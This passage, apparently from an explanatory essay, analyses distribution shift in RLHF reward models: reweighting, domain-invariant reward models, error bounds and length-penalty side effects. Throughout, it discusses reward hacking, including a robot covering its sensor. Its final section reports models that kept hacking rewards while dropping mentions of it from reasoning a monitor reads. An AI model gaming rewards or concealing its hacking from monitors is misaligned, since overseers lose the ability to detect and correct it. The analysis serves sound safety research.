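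Progress therefore requires an assumption about where the reward can be trusted. Everitt and colleagues assume that it is correct in some known states, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory, and corrupt in only a limited number of others.

The boundary of the support is of limited use for language models. Wahi points out that a standard model gives some positive probability to every allowed finite sequence of text, so hardly any response is outside its support. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion won't appear in a dataset of a few thousand rated drafts. If training makes that response common, the raters' old scores contain no direct evidence about it, even though every density ratio is finite.

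## What experiments on reward models show

The two readings of decoupling imply different remedies. Under covariate shift within the support of the training data, reweighting the old labels should help. If the relation between a situation and its true reward has changed, an engineer needs new labels or a variable that accounts for the change.

If reweighting failed, though, the reason would be unclear. Reweighting also doesn't help if the reward model is correctly specified, and it can do harm if a few examples carry most of the weight.

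### Reweighting old preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model trained to imitate example answers. People choose between pairs of its answers, engineers train a reward model on those choices, and reinforcement learning then changes the language model to raise the score the reward model gives its answers. After a while the score may keep rising while people's opinion of the answers stagnates or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as covariate shift under misspecification, the same problem as fitting a straight line to a curve.

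Their reward model R gives a number to each response a to a prompt s. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers one response:

P(a₁ preferred to a₀ | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(s, a₀) − R(s, a₁))).

Training chooses the reward model R that makes people's recorded choices most probable. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting of R's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. The best R for the starting model's answers then generally differs from the best R for the current policy's answers, and collecting more comparisons of the starting model's answers won't remove the difference.

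With π₁ for the starting model and π for the current policy, the importance weight of a pair is

w = [π(a₁|s) / π₁(a₁|s)] · [π(a₀|s) / π₁(a₀|s)].

The full ratio of joint distributions also contains the probability of the person's choice, in both the numerator and the denominator. These cancel only if people would still make the same choices, which is the covariate shift assumption. The weights are easier to compute than in most applications, because both language models assign a probability to any text. The method needs no new answers or labels.

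Retraining the reward model after every update would be impractical, so Ackermann and colleagues train the policy in two or three stages and retrain the reward model between them. They also change the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. Standard training uses the starting model as the reference throughout, but their method switches to the latest policy at each stage, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate on that policy's outputs.

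The first test used a toy problem in which an action is a point in a square and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Under standard training the true reward rose and then fell, but with reweighted retraining the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

In the language experiments, a large "gold" reward model took the place of human raters. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer.

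| Task and language model | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. The other rows each come from a single run, so the chatbot gains of 2 to 4 points could be partly noise. In a further summarization test, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with three stages. The language model GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the results in that test.

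These results provide little evidence about whether overoptimization against human raters is covariate shift. The gold model is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, so the scoring rule stayed the same by construction. The experiments test whether the method works under a known covariate shift.

### How much of the gain came from the weights?

Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the retrained reward model's excess loss that is proportional to W, the largest weight. For typical models, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if W doubles, keeping the bound the same takes about four times as many comparisons.

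Weights grow quickly for text because the probability ratios of successive tokens (words or pieces of words) multiply. If a policy makes each token of a 50-token summary 5% more probable, the whole summary becomes about 11 times as probable, and a pair of such summaries has a weight of about 130.

For the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to a power, as Shimodaira had proposed, and used a power of 0.001. This turns a weight of 130 into 1.005 and a weight of a million into 1.014. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less probable still gets a weight of about 0.9. The retrained reward model must have been close to what equal weights would have produced.

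An ablation on summarization, which changed one part of the method at a time, supports the same conclusion. Standard training reached 59.6% in these runs. Moving the reference of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from the new reference. Retraining the reward model added about 1 point with two stages and about 4 with three. Each figure comes from a single run, and in the main experiment the standard deviation across seeds was 2 to 3 points.

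The success of the new reference suggests that the original reward model remained useful for policies farther from the starting model than the standard penalty allowed. Weakening the penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

So the toy problem, which used the weights at full strength, is better evidence for reweighting than the language experiments. The method may well be worth using for language models, but its success there only weakly supports the theory behind it.

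### When new labels do better

A more direct test of the two readings is to compare what a reward model gains from unlabelled data with what it gains from new labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025) provide such comparisons in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, although their aim was to build reward models for settings where nobody has collected preferences.

Their method, DIAL, trains one language model with two outputs. One output learns to tell labelled source texts from unlabelled target texts, while the language model learns to represent them so that they can't be told apart. The other output learns preferences from the source labels. The hope is that these preferences will carry over to the target texts if the model represents both kinds of text similarly. The supporting theorem assumes a single true reward for both. Without that assumption, matching the inputs would not guarantee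 that the preferences carry over, as in the example of the reader of property news who changed their mind about the same articles.

Wu and Choudhury translated English questions and answers from Reddit into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Averaged over nine combinations of language and topic, a reward model trained only on English preferences was right for 62% of the translated pairs. DIAL and a model trained on labels in the target language were both right for 66%. Labels for the translated texts therefore improved accuracy no more than unlabelled translations did, as covariate shift predicts. This is unsurprising, because the preferences came from the same Reddit data in every language.

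In another experiment, the source labels were ratings of short argument fragments and the target labels were scores for whole student essays. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.52 without adaptation and 0.58 with DIAL, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on essay scores. Adapting with unlabelled essays therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. Adding the fragment ratings to the essay-score training data raised the correlation by only 0.003.

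A change in the relation would produce this pattern, and the relation may have changed, since scoring an essay is a different exercise from rating a fragment. But essays also fall outside the training support, which would produce much the same result. They have properties that no fragment has, such as an overall structure, and the fragment ratings contain no evidence about how to value those properties. To separate the explanations, one could ask the essay graders to score some of the old fragments. If their scores agreed with the old ratings, the gap in training coverage would explain the result.

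### A bound on the reward error

How far can a reward model's training error be trusted once the policy has moved? Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, answer with a bound that follows from importance weighting in two steps. Let e be the reward model's score minus the true reward. Its average under the current policy equals the average of w·e over the training distribution, where w is the importance weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the root mean square of w times the root mean square of e. Hence

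|average error in use| ≤ C · √L, with C = √(1 + χ²).

L is the mean squared error on the training distribution, and χ² is the divergence between the policy-induced distribution and the training distribution. Tang and colleagues call C the coverage coefficient.

In the cleaning-robot example, the proxy is wrong only when something covers the sensor, and then it is wrong by 1. Covered runs made up 1% of training, so L is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. When covered runs rise to 71%, 1 + χ² is 50.6 and its square root, C, is about 7.1. Using 50.6 as C by mistake would give a bound of 5, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. The correct bound is C√L, or 0.71. The robot earns the proxy reward in 81% of runs and leaves the office clean in 10%, so the actual error is also 0.71.

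The bound is almost exact here because all the error is on covered runs, which also have a large weight, 71. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality becomes an equality when the weights and errors are proportional. If the robot instead improves to 90% clean runs and the covered share stays at 1%, the bound is 0.10 but the actual error is only 0.01.

Now suppose covered runs were rarer in training, say one in a million. √L falls to 0.001, but the coefficient C rises to about 710, so the bound is still 0.71. An engineer with a thousand labelled runs would almost certainly have no covered run and would measure a training error of zero. Multiplying that by any finite estimate of C would give a bound of zero, while the true error was 0.71.

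If training never included a covered sensor, the density ratio for covered runs is infinite, so training data and policy drift together no longer bound the error, which is still 0.71. Tang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the policy produces only what the training distribution could also produce.

Language models satisfy the assumption in theory, since they give every text some probability, but the coefficient C can be very large. 1 + χ² is always at least the exponential of the KL divergence. With a root mean squared training error of 0.1, the bound falls below 1, the largest error possible, only if C is below 10, which requires a KL divergence below about 4.6. At a divergence of 20, C would be at least 22,000. The bound is more useful for explaining why reward models fail than for guaranteeing that a particular one won't.

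The bound has two further limits. L measures error against the true reward, which pairwise preferences don't usually reveal. And like the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, it assumes a single true reward, so it doesn't cover a designer who changes their mind.

### A length penalty with side effects

Engineers often deal with flaws in a reward model one at a time. For example, reward models tend to favour long answers, so an engineer may subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can redirect optimization toward another feature that the reward model wrongly favours.

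They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a published reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs. From no penalty to the strongest, the following changed:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
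| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and a measure of sycophancy was unchanged within the margin of error. Runs without the penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

The experiment shows less clearly how the penalty did this. Lamparth and colleagues explain it by proposing that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models prefer confident answers anyway, which fits the rise in confidence. Trivia accuracy could also have fallen for a more direct reason, such as the model leaving out reasoning that used to help it.

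In training runs by Lamparth and colleagues, the policy didn't substitute sycophancy for brevity, though sycophancy might have seemed a more likely side effect because the two were correlated. They analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors, according to other users, were in the wrong. Responses that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

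They also tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of chatbot prompts. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five models now preferred shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Pooling the prompts had hidden this, much as pooling environments reversed the slope in the simulation of confounding. When they used the corrected models to select the best of several answers, some results improved and others got worse, including one case in which accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

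### Why a fixed audit can't certify the repair

Benchmarks score reward models on a fixed collection of responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They prove that no score computed on this collection can distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every response in it.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a language model gives padded answers with a true reward of 0.5, short correct answers with a reward of 1, and short, confident wrong answers with a reward of 0. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's proxy reward, then rescales the results. Without a length penalty, this multiplies the odds of a padded answer by 9, and with one it divides them by 3. In both cases, the proxy gives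 the two kinds of short answer the same reward.

Reference models A and B both give padded answers half the time. Of A's short answers 90% are correct, and of B's 10%.

| Reference model | Length penalty | Padded | Short, correct | Short, wrong | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.54 |
| A | Yes | 25% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 0.80 |
| B | No | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.46 |
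| B | Yes | 25% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 0.20 |

The penalty helps with A and does harm with B, even though the reward model, the penalty and the true reward of each answer are the same in both cases. Any audit on a fixed set of answers is also the same, because it doesn't depend on which reference model the engineer will train.

Lamparth and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, by varying only the reference model. Their construction covers four outcomes. In a clean success, the true reward rises and no other unwanted feature changes. In a contaminated success, the true reward rises but another unwanted feature changes, as false confidence does with model A. In bias substitution, which occurs with model B, another unwanted feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise. In overcorrection, the true reward falls and no other unwanted feature changes.

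The example shows covariate shift and is not evidence of concept shift, because the true reward of every answer stays fixed and only the frequencies of the answers differ. The audit fails because it doesn't show how often the trained policy will give each kind of answer. An engineer who could sort unlabelled answers from the policy into the three kinds could calculate the 0.80 and the 0.20 without new labels, using those from the audit. Recording only the length of the answers would not be enough, because short answers are mostly right from one model and mostly wrong from the other.

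Many benchmarks check only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, so they also miss differences in the scale of its rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but squares the factor by which training multiplies the odds of a padded answer. A factor of 9 would become 81, and the share of padded answers would rise from 90% to almost 99%.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the policy-induced distributions is enough to identify which of the four outcomes a repair produced. The test is to train or select one policy with the original reward and another with the repaired reward, then compare their average true reward and their averages for every other unwanted feature. The result nearly restates the definitions, since the test measures the quantities that define the four outcomes. It is useful in practice because it specifies what to report. They recommend using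 at least two reference models of different lineages and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A repair that passes could still have shifted optimization onto a feature that nobody measured, or changed a feature's distribution without changing its average.

They found that none of 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning reports all of this. In five, the true reward fell in some setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 measured an improvement in the trained policy but didn't report enough about other features to rule out side effects. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true reward. Most of these corrections may work, but the published results aren't enough to show that they do.

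The test also requires measuring the true reward of the new policy's answers, which usually means collecting new labels. Needing new labels is therefore not a sure sign of concept shift. New labels are also the simplest remedy when the rule is unchanged but the old labels include too few examples of the new behaviour.

### When training changes what a monitor reads

A monitor can stop tracking a model's behaviour because training acts on the text the monitor reads. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

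During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google treats as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

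The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of reward hacks, not of all solutions, whereas the 61% is a relative fall in how often certain words appear. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The much larger fall in hacking vocabulary could mean that the model still mentioned many hacks but discussed them more briefly, so it doesn't show that 61% of openly discussed hacks disappeared.

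For a monitor that reads only the reasoning, the relation between text and behaviour has changed. Suppose 20% of solutions were hacks at the start, honest solutions never mention hacking, and the monitor flags every mention. The hack rate then rises to 25.2%, but the flag rate falls from 17.8% to 16.0%. Among solutions without a flag, the share of hacks rises from 2.7% to 10.9%. Correcting for prior probability shift with the old catch rate of 88.8% would add false reassurance, because it would give an estimated hack rate of 18%, lower than at the start.

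This is concept shift in the sense that Gama and colleagues call real drift, because P(hack|reasoning) has changed. It is not the strict form, because the reasoning has changed too. If the monitor also receives the solutions, and the signs of hacking in them are reliable, the rule for what counts as a hack can stay the same while silent hacks become more common. That is covariate shift again. Google could presumably count the silent hacks because the solutions contained such signs.

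The robot covered its sensor because that was another way to earn the same reward, but here training acted directly on the text that a monitor would read. Training could therefore reduce the mentions of hacking without reducing the hacking. This means that adding the reasoning to a monitor's input helps less if training also shapes the reasoning.

An input-only detector could have flagged such a large fall in hacking vocabulary. But as with the robot's rising reward rate, the alarm wouldn't have shown whether the model had stopped hacking or only stopped mentioning it.
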